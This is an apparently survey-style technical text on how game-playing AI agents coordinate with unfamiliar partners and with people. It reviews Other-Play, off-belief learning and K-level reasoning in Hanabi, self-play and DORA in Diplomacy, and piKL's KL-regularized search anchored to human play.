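"The Hanabi Challenge" first measured how well existing methods did in self-play. Its strongest general-purpose learner, the Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent, trained for 20 billion steps and averaged 22.73 points in two-player games, close to the 22.99 of SmartBot, the best hand-written program for two players. With five players it averaged only 16.80, far below the hand-written program WTFWThat. The Bayesian Action Decoder, a method designed for Hanabi, averaged 23.92 with two players.

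The test with unfamiliar teammates used ten of these actor-critic agents from separate training runs and the best agent from a second method, Rainbow. Each averaged at least 20 points in two-player games with copies of itself. Their scores fell sharply when they played with one another, and some scored close to zero with every other agent. Neither method could make use of the sample games, so the test measured only whether the agents' conventions happened to match.

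Rainbow agents from different runs, however, learned nearly identical strategies, mostly hinting numbers to signal that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect this is partly because Rainbow agents remember only the last action, which leaves little room for elaborate conventions. Hu and colleagues saw a similar effect. After the training change described below, their simplest networks agreed best across training runs.

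Hand-written programs can also fail with new partners. SmartBot interprets every move as if its partner were also SmartBot. When Bard and colleagues paired it with a learning agent, it crashed because the agent made moves that SmartBot's code did not allow for.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play to stop agents from relying on arbitrary choices that a partner from another run might make differently. The method requires a list of the game's symmetries, or ways to relabel the game without changing anything important. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways to reorder the five colors. The rules treat all colors alike, so a team that swaps "red" and "blue" throughout a game gets the same score.

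Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for the pair that maximizes

E_φ[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a relabeling drawn at random and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy with its labels changed accordingly. In practice, each agent gets its own random reordering of the colors at the start of every training game. A card that one agent sees as blue may look green to the other. The agents cannot use "blue" to mean "play your first card", because the partner sees the hint as blue only one time in five. In the lever game, relabeling shuffles the nine equal levers in the same way and leaves the 0.9 lever as the only one the players can both find.

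Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the partner's designer can do no better than to use it too. The proof assumes that the game comes without labels, so no designer can prefer one color over another.

Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged, at 23.93. Hu and colleagues also tried an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or not certain to be either. This task alone raised the cross-play score to 17.65, probably because it encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards. Combining it with Other-Play raised the score to 22.07.

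Other-Play blocks only conventions that treat interchangeable things differently. One Other-Play agent learned that every color hint means "play your fifth card", which the method allows because reordering the colors doesn't change the convention. It also allows conventions based on card numbers, which are not interchangeable because a 1 always comes before a 2. Most Other-Play agents learned to use number hints to point out playable cards.

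A later experiment casts some doubt on how reliably Other-Play works. Yu and colleagues added it to three self-play algorithms and trained ten agents for each combination. Cross-play scores were lower with Other-Play for all three algorithms, for example 11.35 with it and 14.12 without it for the Simplified Action Decoder. The standard errors were about 1 point, so it is uncertain whether Other-Play did harm, but there was no sign that it helped. The agents Yu and colleagues trained differed only in the random seed, whereas those of Hu and colleagues also differed in network design, which may partly explain the conflicting results.

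### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) addressed the cause of arbitrary conventions more directly in *Off-Belief Learning*. In self-play, what a hint means depends on when the partner gives it, and when the partner gives it depends on how it expects the hint to be read. Many different meanings are consistent with this circular dependence, and each training run ends in one of them.

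Off-belief learning breaks the circle by interpreting the past and planning the future with different policies. The agent reads every past action as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen it, but expects all future actions to come from the policy it is learning, π₁. The value of an action a, for a player who has observed the history h, is

Q(a | h) = E[r + V(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the value of the resulting state s′ if everyone plays π₁ from then on. The average runs over the hidden cards, with the probabilities they would have if π₀ had made all the earlier moves. The agent then chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q/T), where T is a small number that lets it mix between nearly equal options.

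The resulting policy is unique for a given π₀ and T. On the last turn there are no later moves to consider, so the best choice depends only on the rewards and the beliefs, and π₀ fixes the beliefs. Once the last turn is settled, the same reasoning applies to the turn before it, and so on back to the start. Two laboratories that agreed on π₀ and computed this policy exactly would get the same agent without exchanging anything else.

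π₀ is usually a player that acts at random. When a random player hints that a card is green, you learn only the card's color, because the player had no reason for choosing that hint. Hu and colleagues call the resulting policy grounded because it relies only on facts that the hints reveal. The agent still gives useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on those facts later.

"Off-Belief Learning" illustrates the problem with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. Alice can switch on a light at no penalty, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or end the game for 1 point. A correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and declining to guess earns 0.5. In self-play, the pair uses the light as a code and earns 10, but when agents from separate runs meet, about half the pairs have opposite codes and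 lose 10. In off-belief learning, Bob interprets the light as if Alice had acted at random, so he learns nothing from it and takes the 0.5. Alice's best option is then to remove the barrier, which earns 10 − 5 = 5 and works with a partner from any run.

Hanabi has too many situations to calculate the beliefs exactly, so Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a player's own hand as if π₀ had made the earlier moves. During training, the agent samples a hand from this network, simulates its action and the partner's reply with that hand, and learns from the result. This requires a simulator that can start from any imagined position.

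Agents trained this way averaged 20.92 points when paired with themselves and 20.85 when paired with agents from other training runs. A two-player team can therefore score nearly 21 points without using conventions. The agents knew both the color and the number of more than 60 percent of the cards they played.

The process can then repeat with the finished policy as the new π₀. A level 2 agent interprets hints as if a level 1 agent had given them. Because level 1 agents share useful facts, a level 2 agent can infer that a hinted card is probably important, and that a partner who passes up an apparently good move probably knows a reason not to make it. Conventions return at this stage, but they develop from the behavior of the level below, which is nearly the same in every run. Level 4 scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play.

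The guarantee covers only games in which players take turns. If both players act at once and the game then ends, as in the lever game, there are no past actions for off-belief learning to reinterpret, so it becomes ordinary self-play. Researchers can put the simultaneous moves in an artificial order and hide each move until both players have moved, but the result may depend on the order they choose.

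### K-level reasoning

K-level reasoning comes from behavioral game theory, where it models how people think about each other's choices. A level 1 agent learns the best response to a random partner, a level 2 agent learns the best response to level 1, and so on. Unlike in off-belief learning, each level learns to play with a partner that stays one level lower for the rest of the game. A level 1 agent learns that hints are wasted on a random partner, and it averages only about 4 points in Hanabi when paired with a copy of itself.

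Hu and colleagues tried k-level reasoning in their Other-Play work but gave it up after cross-play scores of around 2. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) made it work in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, mainly by training five levels at the same time. When they trained the levels one after another, each learned the quirks of the finished agent below it, as the 2017 negotiation agents had with their fixed partner. A level 5 agent lost all three lives in 0.4 percent of games with the level 4 agent it had trained with, but in 19.8 percent of games with level 4 agents from other runs. Training all the levels together cut the 19.8 percent to 0.6 percent, since the partner kept changing and was harder to overfit.

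The cross-play score rose from 17.17 to 22.14. It reached 23.29 when Cui and colleagues added a final agent that learned to play with all the levels at once, mostly the top two. This approach needs neither a list of symmetries nor a simulator that can start from imagined positions.

### Scores with an imitation policy

None of these methods trains on records of human play. To estimate how well their agents would do with people, Hu and colleagues trained an imitation policy on games from the website Board Game Arena, 240,954 with two players and 113,900 with three. The table gives the agents' average scores in three-player games. For cross-play, the three agents came from three different runs. The last column averages the scores of teams with two agents and one imitation policy and teams with one agent and two imitation policies.

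| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 22.71 | 22.50 | 14.09 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.19 | 22.85 | 13.96 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.38 | 23.02 | 13.88 |

Other-Play has the highest self-play score and the lowest scores in the other two columns. Off-belief learning almost closes the gap between self-play and cross-play, but it improves play with the imitation policy much less. Between levels 2 and 4, the cross-play score rose by half a point, while the score with the imitation policy stayed the same within the margin of error. Teams of only imitation policies averaged 17.46. These policies are weaker players than any of the trained agents, but they share conventions.

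In two-player games, Other-Play scored closer to level 4 of off-belief learning in cross-play (21.77 against 23.76) than with the imitation policy (8.55 against 16.76). Cui and colleagues measured 16.59 for the best K-level agent and 16.00 for off-belief learning, both with an imitation policy. These scores are too close to rank the two methods.

### People as partners

There is much less evidence from real people than from imitation policies, which only stand in for them. The 20 members of a board game club who averaged 9.15 points with a self-play agent averaged 15.75 with Hu and colleagues' best Other-Play agent. They knew Hanabi but were not experts, and they received no information about either agent. Different people played the same deck with each of the two agents, and the Other-Play team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on 3 and the same on 2.

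This is a clear improvement, but teams still lost all three lives in 45 percent of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 85 percent with the self-play agent. Hu and colleagues scored these games by counting the cards placed before the loss. Under the published rules, those games would score zero, so the averages would be at most 13.75 for the Other-Play agent and 3.75 for the self-play agent.

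*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) also asked people what they thought of their partners. Participants played with an Other-Play agent and with SmartBot, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly all the subjective measures, including trust, teamwork and how well they understood their partner. They generally viewed the Other-Play agent negatively. SmartBot was not built to adapt to people, but its rules are fixed and a person can come to understand them.

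### Why agreement between agents is not enough

Agents with high cross-play scores may share an unusual convention. If the red 1 and 2 are on the table and your partner has just drawn the red 3, hinting "3" or "red" would be a reasonable way to tell them to play it. Hu and colleagues trained one group of agents that preferred number hints, using Other-Play, and another that preferred color hints, using an extra reward for color hints early in training. The Other-Play agents averaged 22.81 points with agents from their own group and 4.05 with agents from the color group.

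Yu and colleagues paired 30 agents from three self-play methods in all 900 combinations. For each pairing, they measured how often the new partner would have chosen the same action as the partner the agent had trained with. Scores rose almost linearly with this similarity (correlations between 0.87 and 0.91). All the partners were artificial, but if the pattern extends to people, how well an agent cooperates with them will depend on how closely its training partners resembled them.

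Agents trained without human data can resemble human players only where people's conventions follow from the game itself. Some conventions evidently do. At higher levels of off-belief learning, agents came to rely on color and number hints about equally, like the imitation policy, although they had never seen a human game. But Hu and colleagues point out that their agents lack two human habits. People discard as predictably as possible, and they adapt to each other and form new conventions during a game. In 2022, researchers returned to Hanabi and anchored training to human games, from which agents could learn at least some of these habits directly.

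## 2019 to 2021: Diplomacy learned without human games

Hanabi players share one score, so they all benefit from understanding each other. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory, and each needs help from rivals who may attack them later. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers trained Diplomacy agents by self-play, first starting from a model of human players and then from scratch. The agent trained from scratch beat top human players in a two-player version of the game but did poorly among human-like agents in the full seven-player game.

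### Orders, support and scoring

The Diplomacy board is a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centers. Each player runs one country and starts with three or four armies and fleets. Holding more centers lets a player build more units, and a player who holds 18 centers wins. On each turn, all players secretly write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. There are no dice, so only the orders decide what happens.

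All units are equally strong, so an attacker needs help to push past a defender. In an example from *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020), France orders its army in Paris to move to Burgundy, and Germany sends an army there from Munich. The sides are equal, so neither gets in. If France also orders its army in Marseille to support the move, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. Italy can prevent this by attacking Marseille, which cancels the support.

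Players can also support each other's units, and winning without such help is nearly impossible. The support must match the supported order exactly. If a neighbor supports the Paris army's move to Burgundy and the army goes to Picardy instead, the support does nothing. Two allies who have not agreed on who attacks and who supports therefore face much the same problem as strangers in the lever game.

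Diplomacy players normally negotiate before each turn. Researchers began with the no-press variant, which forbids messages, so players can only signal through their orders. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes some of these signals. For example, supporting another player's unit can propose an alliance, and ordering a convoy to Switzerland proposes a draw. The rules don't assign that meaning to the convoy order, so players have to know the convention.

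A win counts as 1 and the players in a drawn game divide that 1 between them, so the average score is 1/7, or about 14.3 percent. A common way to divide it is sum-of-squares scoring, which gives player i the share

C_i² / Σ C_j²,

where C is the number of centers each player holds. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centers would score about 66, 23 and 11 percent. To compare two agents, researchers usually have one copy of the first play against six copies of the second, and then swap them. An agent that is exactly as good as its six opponents scores 14.3 percent.

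### Self-play that starts from imitation

Paquette and colleagues collected 156,468 human games and trained an imitation policy, DipNet, on them. They then trained it by self-play, with the same network playing all seven countries. They rewarded the network for winning and gave it smaller rewards for gaining supply centers.

The self-play agent was about as strong as DipNet overall. One copy won 14.0 percent of its games against six DipNets, while one DipNet won 6.2 percent against six copies of the self-play agent. The two agents differed more in how they cooperated. Paquette and colleagues counted how often agents supported another player's unit and how often that support was effective, meaning the attack or defense would have failed without it.

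| Players | Supports given to another player's unit | Share of those that were effective |
|---|---|---|
| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| People, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| DipNet | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

Self-play made the agent offer support to others more often, but only half as large a share of it made a difference. In Hanabi, private conventions worked very well among copies of the same agent. Here all seven players were copies, and they still coordinated their support less effectively than before. Paquette and colleagues compare this to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where simple reinforcement learning also fails to find cooperative strategies. (The measure leaves out support that served only as a signal.)

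Anthony and colleagues repeated this kind of training with a better network. The agent's score against six copies of the imitation policy rose for about three million steps and then gradually fell. They had more success with another method that also starts from imitation. For each player, the agent samples 16 possible moves, each a complete set of orders for that player's units. It tries each move against two samples of what the other players might do, and a value network estimates how good the resulting positions are. The agent plays the move with the highest average estimate, and the policy network then learns to imitate these choices.

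Half of the sampled moves came from the original imitation policy, which stayed fixed throughout training. The table shows why this mattered. Each row averages several versions of the method, and the last column uses a mixture of agents from all versions.

| Source of the sampled moves | One agent against six DipNets | One agent against six self-play agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latest policy only | 13.7% | 14.4% |
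| Half latest, half imitation | 21.4% | 15.5% |
| Imitation policy only | 25.5% | 9.3% |

Agents that considered only moves from their own latest policy scored no better than average when playing among DipNets, although they were much stronger players. They scored far better when their options also included human-like moves. Agents that considered only the imitation policy's moves scored best against DipNets but were too weak to compete with the other agents.

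Some drift remained. Compared with the imitation policy, the trained agents supported other players' defenses less often and their attacks more often, and they were less likely to leave their neighbors in peace. Anthony and colleagues did not test the agents against people and used DipNet as a substitute.

### How DORA learns

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues at Facebook, 2021) introduced DORA, an agent trained without any human games. Its networks start with random weights. One network estimates each player's expected score from a position, and another proposes moves.

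A player may have 17 units with an average of 26 legal orders each, so there are often more than 10²⁰ possible moves in a turn. DORA considers only a small number of them. On each turn of a training game, it goes through these steps:

1. The proposal network samples 250 moves for each player, and DORA keeps the 50 it considers most likely.
2. DORA treats the turn as a small game in itself. The payoff for each combination of moves is the value network's estimate of the position that would follow.
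3. It approximates an equilibrium of this small game.
4. It looks for good moves that the proposals missed, by randomly changing the orders of neighboring units in the best moves so far. If one of these variations does clearly better against the equilibrium, DORA adds it and computes the equilibrium again.
5. Each player's move is drawn at random from the equilibrium, except that about one time in ten it is a random candidate.

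For step 3, DORA uses regret matching. If you play rock-paper-scissors with an equal mix of the three moves and your opponent plays rock, your mix averages 0, while paper would have earned 1 and scissors would have lost 1. Your regrets are therefore 1 for paper, 0 for rock and −1 for scissors. You then play the moves with positive regret in proportion to that regret, so in the next round you play only paper. If your opponent now plays scissors, you lose 1, while rock would have won 1 and scissors would have tied. Adding these differences to your earlier regrets gives 2 for rock, 1 for paper and 0 for scissors, so you next play rock two thirds of the time and paper one third. If both players continue like this, their average play approaches the equilibrium.

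DORA then updates its networks. If σ(a) is the equilibrium probability of the combined move a, and f(s, a) is the position it leads to from s, the value estimate V changes according to

V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α[r(s) + γ Σ σ(a) V(f(s, a))],

where r is any immediate reward, α is the learning rate and γ discounts later rewards. In words, the value of a position moves toward the average value of the positions one turn later, if everyone plays the equilibrium. The proposal network learns to propose the equilibrium's moves.

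The search for missed moves proved important. An earlier version of the agent, playing France, left an army where Austria could trap it with either of two moves out of more than four million. The agent hadn't considered either move, but human players soon found them. The final agent proposes such a move.

### Superhuman play with two players

Bakhtin and colleagues first tested the method on France vs. Austria, a popular two-player version of Diplomacy with the same map and rules. A player with a given number of units has as many moves to choose from as in the full game, but the game is two-player zero-sum, so neither player has anyone to cooperate with. They prove that an idealized version of the algorithm converges to an equilibrium in games of this kind.

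Five leading human players, including the top-ranked player on webdiplomacy.net, played 26 games against DORA. They could practice against it as much as they liked beforehand. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73 percent as France, the harder side. It averaged 87 percent over both sides, or 78 percent after correcting for luck in its own random choices.

DORA was still far from an equilibrium. No opponent could average more than a 50 percent win rate over the two sides against an equilibrium strategy, but an agent trained to beat DORA won 90.5 percent of the time. DORA beat people despite its unfamiliar style, but it was far easier to exploit than those results suggest.

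### A different equilibrium with seven players

For the full game, Bakhtin and colleagues trained another DORA agent from random weights. One of its opponents was SearchBot, from Gray, Lerer and colleagues' *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020). SearchBot also looks one turn ahead and approximates an equilibrium, but its networks were trained on human games. In anonymous play on webdiplomacy.net, SearchBot had an average score of 26.6 percent and ranked 17th of the site's 901 no-press players.

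The table gives the score of one copy of the agent on the left against six copies of the agent at the top.

| One copy of | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |

One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0 percent, somewhat below average. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1 percent. If DORA were the weaker player, SearchBot should have done well in the second test. The results fit better with each agent playing well by its own conventions and doing badly when the other six players follow different ones.

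The clearest evidence for this comes from two DORA agents whose training differed only in the random seed. One scored 7.5 percent against six copies of the other, which scored 3.2 percent against six copies of the first. Two runs are a small sample, but both scores are far below the 14.3 percent expected of equally strong players.

Conventions probably explain only part of DORA's difficulty with SearchBot. An agent trained from scratch without step 4 scored 3.5 percent against six SearchBots, and a short period of further training with that step raised its score to 8.0 percent. So the agent had scored poorly partly because it had not yet discovered some good moves, and DORA may still have been missing some too. More training could help DORA find them, but it would not by itself lead DORA to human conventions.

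In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues entered a DORA agent in a tournament with people, where its average score was 13 percent. Three expert players then reviewed some of its games without knowing which agent they were watching. One thought it signaled support sensibly but misjudged what people were likely to do. Another said it attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it.

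### Starting from human play

Bakhtin and colleagues also ran the training with networks that had first learned from human games. They called the method deep Nash value iteration (DNVI). In a second version, DNVI-NPU ("no proposal update"), the original human-trained network always proposed the moves considered during training games. A separate proposal network learned from the results, but the agent used it only after training. Neither version searched for moves that the proposals had missed.

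| Agent | Training updates | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNVI | 100,000 | 30.6% | 20.5% |
| DNVI | 300,000 | 25.3% | 18.6% |
| DNVI-NPU | 50,000 | 45.6% | 36.3% |
| DNVI-NPU | 100,000 | 41.4% | 34.3% |
| DNVI-NPU | 300,000 | 35.9% | 28.4% |
| DORA | 600,000 | 22.8% | 11.0% |

Starting from human play made a large difference. After 50,000 updates, DNVI-NPU, which started this way, scored more than three times as much against six SearchBots as DORA, which learned from scratch. The newer network design doesn't explain the gap, because SearchBot rebuilt with it scored only 13.9 percent against six copies of the original.

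Every score in the table fell with further training, however. DNVI's drop against SearchBot is within the margin of error, but DNVI-NPU's, from 36.3 to 28.4 percent, is not. DNVI-NPU scored only 3.2 percent when it joined six DORAs, a little more than SearchBot's 1.1 but far below average. A single DORA scored 2.2 percent among six DNVI-NPU agents. In the 2022 tests, Bakhtin and colleagues retrained both versions and had them play in a varied group of human-like agents. DNVI, which started from human play and then trained without further constraint, averaged 15 percent, barely more than the 14 percent of a search agent that had learned only from human games. DNVI-NPU averaged 20 percent. DNVI's predictions of human moves also became less accurate as training went on.

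A human starting point was not enough because of the training rule. DNVI uses human games only to set its networks' initial weights. After that, the networks learn only from the equilibria the agent computes in games with copies of itself. If the copies begin to use a support order differently from people, the value network learns how positions turn out when everyone uses it that way. The next equilibrium builds on those estimates, which reinforces the new habit. The 2017 negotiation agents, by contrast, kept returning to human dialogues during training.

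DNVI-NPU's frozen proposals work much like the frozen captioner in Lazaridou and colleagues' reranking method, because self-play can only choose among human-like options. This slowed the drift but did not stop it. Once a move is among the 50 candidates, regret matching does not use the probability that a person would play it. A common human move and a very rare one start with an equal chance, and the choice between them depends only on value estimates from games among copies of the agent.

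## 2021 to 2022: planning with a penalty for departing from human play

DNVI-NPU ignored how likely people were to choose each of its candidate moves. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, put these probabilities into the agent's objective. Their method, piKL, scores a policy by its expected reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy departs from a model of human play. The agent's networks learn from human games, without self-play, and the penalty applies only while the agent plans its next move.

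### Reward minus a penalty

Let τ be the anchor policy, which predicts what a person would do in the player's position, and let π be a policy the player might follow instead. Its utility is

U(π) = u(π) − λ D(π‖τ),

where u(π) is the expected reward, given how the others play, and D is the KL divergence with the agent first. The weight λ sets how much reward one unit of divergence costs, so a sensible value depends on the scale of the rewards. Jacob and colleagues used values of 0.1 and below in Diplomacy, where a game is worth between 0 and 1, and values up to 50 in Hanabi, where a game is worth up to 25.

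Suppose for now that each action a has a fixed value Q(a), whatever anyone else does. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the utility. This requires Q(a) − λ ln[π(a)/τ(a)] to be the same for every action, and solving for π gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

The sign ∝ means that the probabilities are in these proportions and add up to 1. Each action's probability is proportional to how often people choose it, multiplied by a factor that grows with the action's value.

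Suppose an agent has two actions, worth 0.2 and 0.3, and people choose the first 90 percent of the time.

- At λ = 1 the proportions are 0.9e^0.2 ≈ 1.10 and 0.1e^0.3 ≈ 0.13, so the second action gets about 11 percent. The agent behaves almost exactly as people do.
- At λ = 0.1 they are 0.9e² ≈ 6.65 and 0.1e³ ≈ 2.01, and the second action gets 23 percent.
- At λ = 0.01 the second action gets 99.96 percent, and the human preference has all but disappeared.

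The middle policy has a utility of 0.216. Copying the anchor would give 0.210. Always taking the second action would give 0.070, because the penalty of 0.1 × ln 10 cancels most of the reward.

The agent plays a rare action as often as the usual one only if the rare action is worth λ ln(τ₁/τ₂) more, where τ₁ and τ₂ are the anchor's probabilities for the usual action and the rare one. In the example this is 0.22 at λ = 0.1. An action that people choose a thousand times less often than the usual one needs an advantage of 0.69 at λ = 0.1, but only 0.007 at λ = 0.001. A small λ therefore mostly settles near-ties in favor of the human choice, while a large one rules out unusual actions unless they are worth much more. If the anchor gives an action zero probability, the agent never plays it, however good it is.

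### Tree search in chess and Go

Chess and Go programs had been using a penalty of this kind for years, although nobody designed it as one. They plan with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations from the current position. At each position in the tree, the simulation tries the move with the highest

Q(a) + c τ(a) √N / (1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the move's average result so far, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries from that position, and c is a constant. τ(a) is the probability a policy network gives to the move. When a simulation reaches a new position, a value network estimates who is winning, and the search updates the averages along the path. At the end, the program plays moves in proportion to how often it tried them.

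Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that these proportions approximate the policy that maximizes

expected value − λ D(τ‖π), with λ = c√N / (N + k),

where k is the number of legal moves. λ shrinks as the search grows, so a longer search relies more on its own results and less on the network. In AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by self-play, τ comes from the program's own training, so the penalty pulls the search toward the program's own habits. If τ comes from human games, the same formula pulls it toward human ones.

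This divergence has the anchor first, whereas piKL's utility has it second. With the two actions and fixed values above, it would give the second action a probability of 11 percent at λ = 1, 32 percent at λ = 0.1 and 91 percent at λ = 0.01. The difference is clearest at the smallest λ, where tree search still plays the usual human move 9 percent of the time and piKL's formula almost never does. Jacob and colleagues chose piKL's order because it made the theory and the programming easier, and they did not find the exact form of the penalty critical.

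For chess, they took τ from Maia, a set of models that imitate players on the website Lichess. Each Maia model learned from about 10 million games between players in one rating band. The strongest, for players rated 1900 to 1999, predicts their moves well but plays clearly worse than they do in all but the fastest games. For Go, the researchers trained their own imitation policy on about 73,000 professional games. They then ran a short search of 50 simulations per move with different values of c. The table shows how often each program's most likely move matched the person's move, and how often the program with search beat the same model without it.

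| c | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: games won | Go: human moves predicted | Go: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

For every c from 10 down to 1, search made the program both stronger and better at predicting human play. Its predictions were worse than the imitation policy's only at c = 0.5. With 50 simulations, c = 2 corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.3, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

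The likely reason is that people plan too, and a network that only imitates their moves captures that planning imperfectly. In chess, search improved the best prediction accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for players rated around 1100, 0.5 points around 1500 and 1.1 points around 1900. The gain also tended to be larger in slower games, where people have more time to think. For the strongest group it rose from 0.8 points in three-minute games to about 2 in the longest ones, though the estimates for long games are rough. Maia's developers had earlier found that search made the predictions worse, but they used a standard chess engine's settings.

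A strong program does not necessarily play like people. Three versions of KataGo, a leading Go program trained by self-play, ranged from strong amateur to superhuman level but predicted only 35 to 43 percent of professional players' moves.

The win rates in the table somewhat overstate the improvement, because both programs sampled moves from their policies and the imitation policy sometimes sampled a blunder. When Jacob and colleagues made both programs favor their most likely moves, the version with c = 2 still won 86 percent of its chess games and 85 percent of its Go games.

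### Hedge and regret

Tree search relies on the players taking turns, so it does not work correctly in Diplomacy, where players move simultaneously. DORA and SearchBot used regret matching instead, and piKL builds on hedge, a related algorithm from the 1990s.

Hedge uses the same regrets (what each action would have earned, minus what you did earn), but gives each action a probability proportional to exp(η × regret), where η is a learning rate. Actions with higher regret become more likely, but none is dropped completely. After the first round of the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, regret matching played only paper, while hedge with η = 1 plays paper 67 percent of the time, rock 24 percent and scissors 9 percent.

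A player's average regret shrinks toward zero as hedge continues, whatever the other players do. If both players in a two-player zero-sum game use hedge, their average policies approach an equilibrium. In other games, the guarantee is weaker, and the players' combined behavior approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, where no player could have done better on average by committing in advance to a single action. Cooperative games often have many such outcomes, and hedge does not favor the ones that people have settled on.

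### piKL-hedge, step by step

The algorithm that Jacob and colleagues introduced, piKL-hedge (for "policy-regularized hedge"), adds the anchor policy to this process. Each player starts with a list of possible actions, the anchor's probability for each one and a value of λ. It then goes through these steps:

1. Set the average reward Q(a) of every action to zero.
2. Give each action a probability proportional to exp{[Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)] / (κ + λ)}, where κ is a number that starts large and shrinks toward zero.
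3. Draw an action from this policy, while the other players draw theirs.
4. For each of your own actions, including those you did not draw, work out what it would have earned against the actions the others drew. Update Q(a) with the result.
5. Return to step 2 for the next round. After the last round, average the policies from all the rounds, and play from that average.

The formula in step 2, in the form that Bakhtin and colleagues later gave it, combines average reward with closeness to the anchor. Early on, when Q(a) averages only a few noisy samples, a large κ keeps the probabilities fairly even. As κ approaches zero, the formula becomes τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), which is the solution for fixed values with the average reward in place of the fixed value. For the two actions above with λ = 0.1, the second action has a probability of 35 percent when κ is also 0.1, falling to 23 percent as κ approaches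 zero. The formula reduces to ordinary hedge when λ is zero, and the policy approaches the anchor as λ becomes very large.

After t rounds, κ = 1/(ηt). In their Diplomacy agents, the researchers made κ proportional to how much the player's rewards had varied so far, divided by √t, so that the same settings would work whether a turn's stakes were large or small.

### What the theorems guarantee

Jacob and colleagues proved two theorems about the average policy. One concerns its distance from the anchor, and it holds in any game with any number of players:

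D(average policy‖τ) ≤ (1/λ)(R/T + D*).

Here R is the total regret over T rounds, counting the penalty as part of the player's reward, and D* is the range of possible rewards. Since R grows only logarithmically, R/T approaches zero as T grows, and the bound approaches D*/λ.

The proof is short. The player could have copied the anchor in every round and paid no penalty. Low regret means it did about as well as that, or better, so the penalties it paid cannot exceed what it gained by departing from the anchor, which is at most D*. (*The Consensus Game* (2023), which applies piKL to language models, gives the distance as proportional to λ, but the theorem makes it inversely proportional.)

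This upper limit is often very loose. With the fixed values above and λ = 0.1, the bound is 1, while the actual divergence is 0.07. In Diplomacy, where rewards range from 0 to 1, the bound at λ = 0.1 is 10. An agent could stay within it while always playing a move that people choose once in 20,000 times. At λ = 0.001 the bound is 1,000, which excludes almost nothing. The theorem shows that a larger λ forces the policy closer to the anchor, but only experiments can show how human the policy is at the values researchers use.

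The other theorem applies only to two-player zero-sum games, where the average policies approach an approximate equilibrium of the original game, without the penalty. Neither player could gain more than λβ by switching strategies, where β = ln(1/τ) and τ is the smallest probability the anchor gives any action. If τ is 0.001, the possible gain is 0.69 at λ = 0.1 and 0.007 at λ = 0.001. The guarantee disappears as τ approaches zero, because the best defense in some position might be a move that people never make, and a strongly anchored agent would not make it either.

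Bakhtin and colleagues later showed that in two-player zero-sum games, the policies in the final rounds also converge, not just their average, and that the penalized game has a single equilibrium. Neither result covers seven-player Diplomacy. For games like it, the theory guarantees a coarse correlated equilibrium of the penalized game.

### Anchors and the choice of convention

The penalized game can still have several equilibria when players need to coordinate. In the earlier matching game, two players choose *a* or *b* and earn 1 each if they match. Suppose people choose *a* 60 percent of the time, and both players use this as their anchor. At λ = 1, the only equilibrium has each player choosing *a* about 68 percent of the time. At λ = 0.1, there is one equilibrium in which both almost always choose *a* and another in which both almost always choose *b*. The *b* equilibrium is slightly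 worse for both players because choosing *b* incurs a larger penalty, but neither can gain by switching alone. Chance in the early rounds could lead piKL-hedge to either equilibrium.

A small λ therefore makes the human convention more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In the Diplomacy experiments, the list of possible moves and the estimates of their value also came from human games, which further steered the agent toward human conventions.

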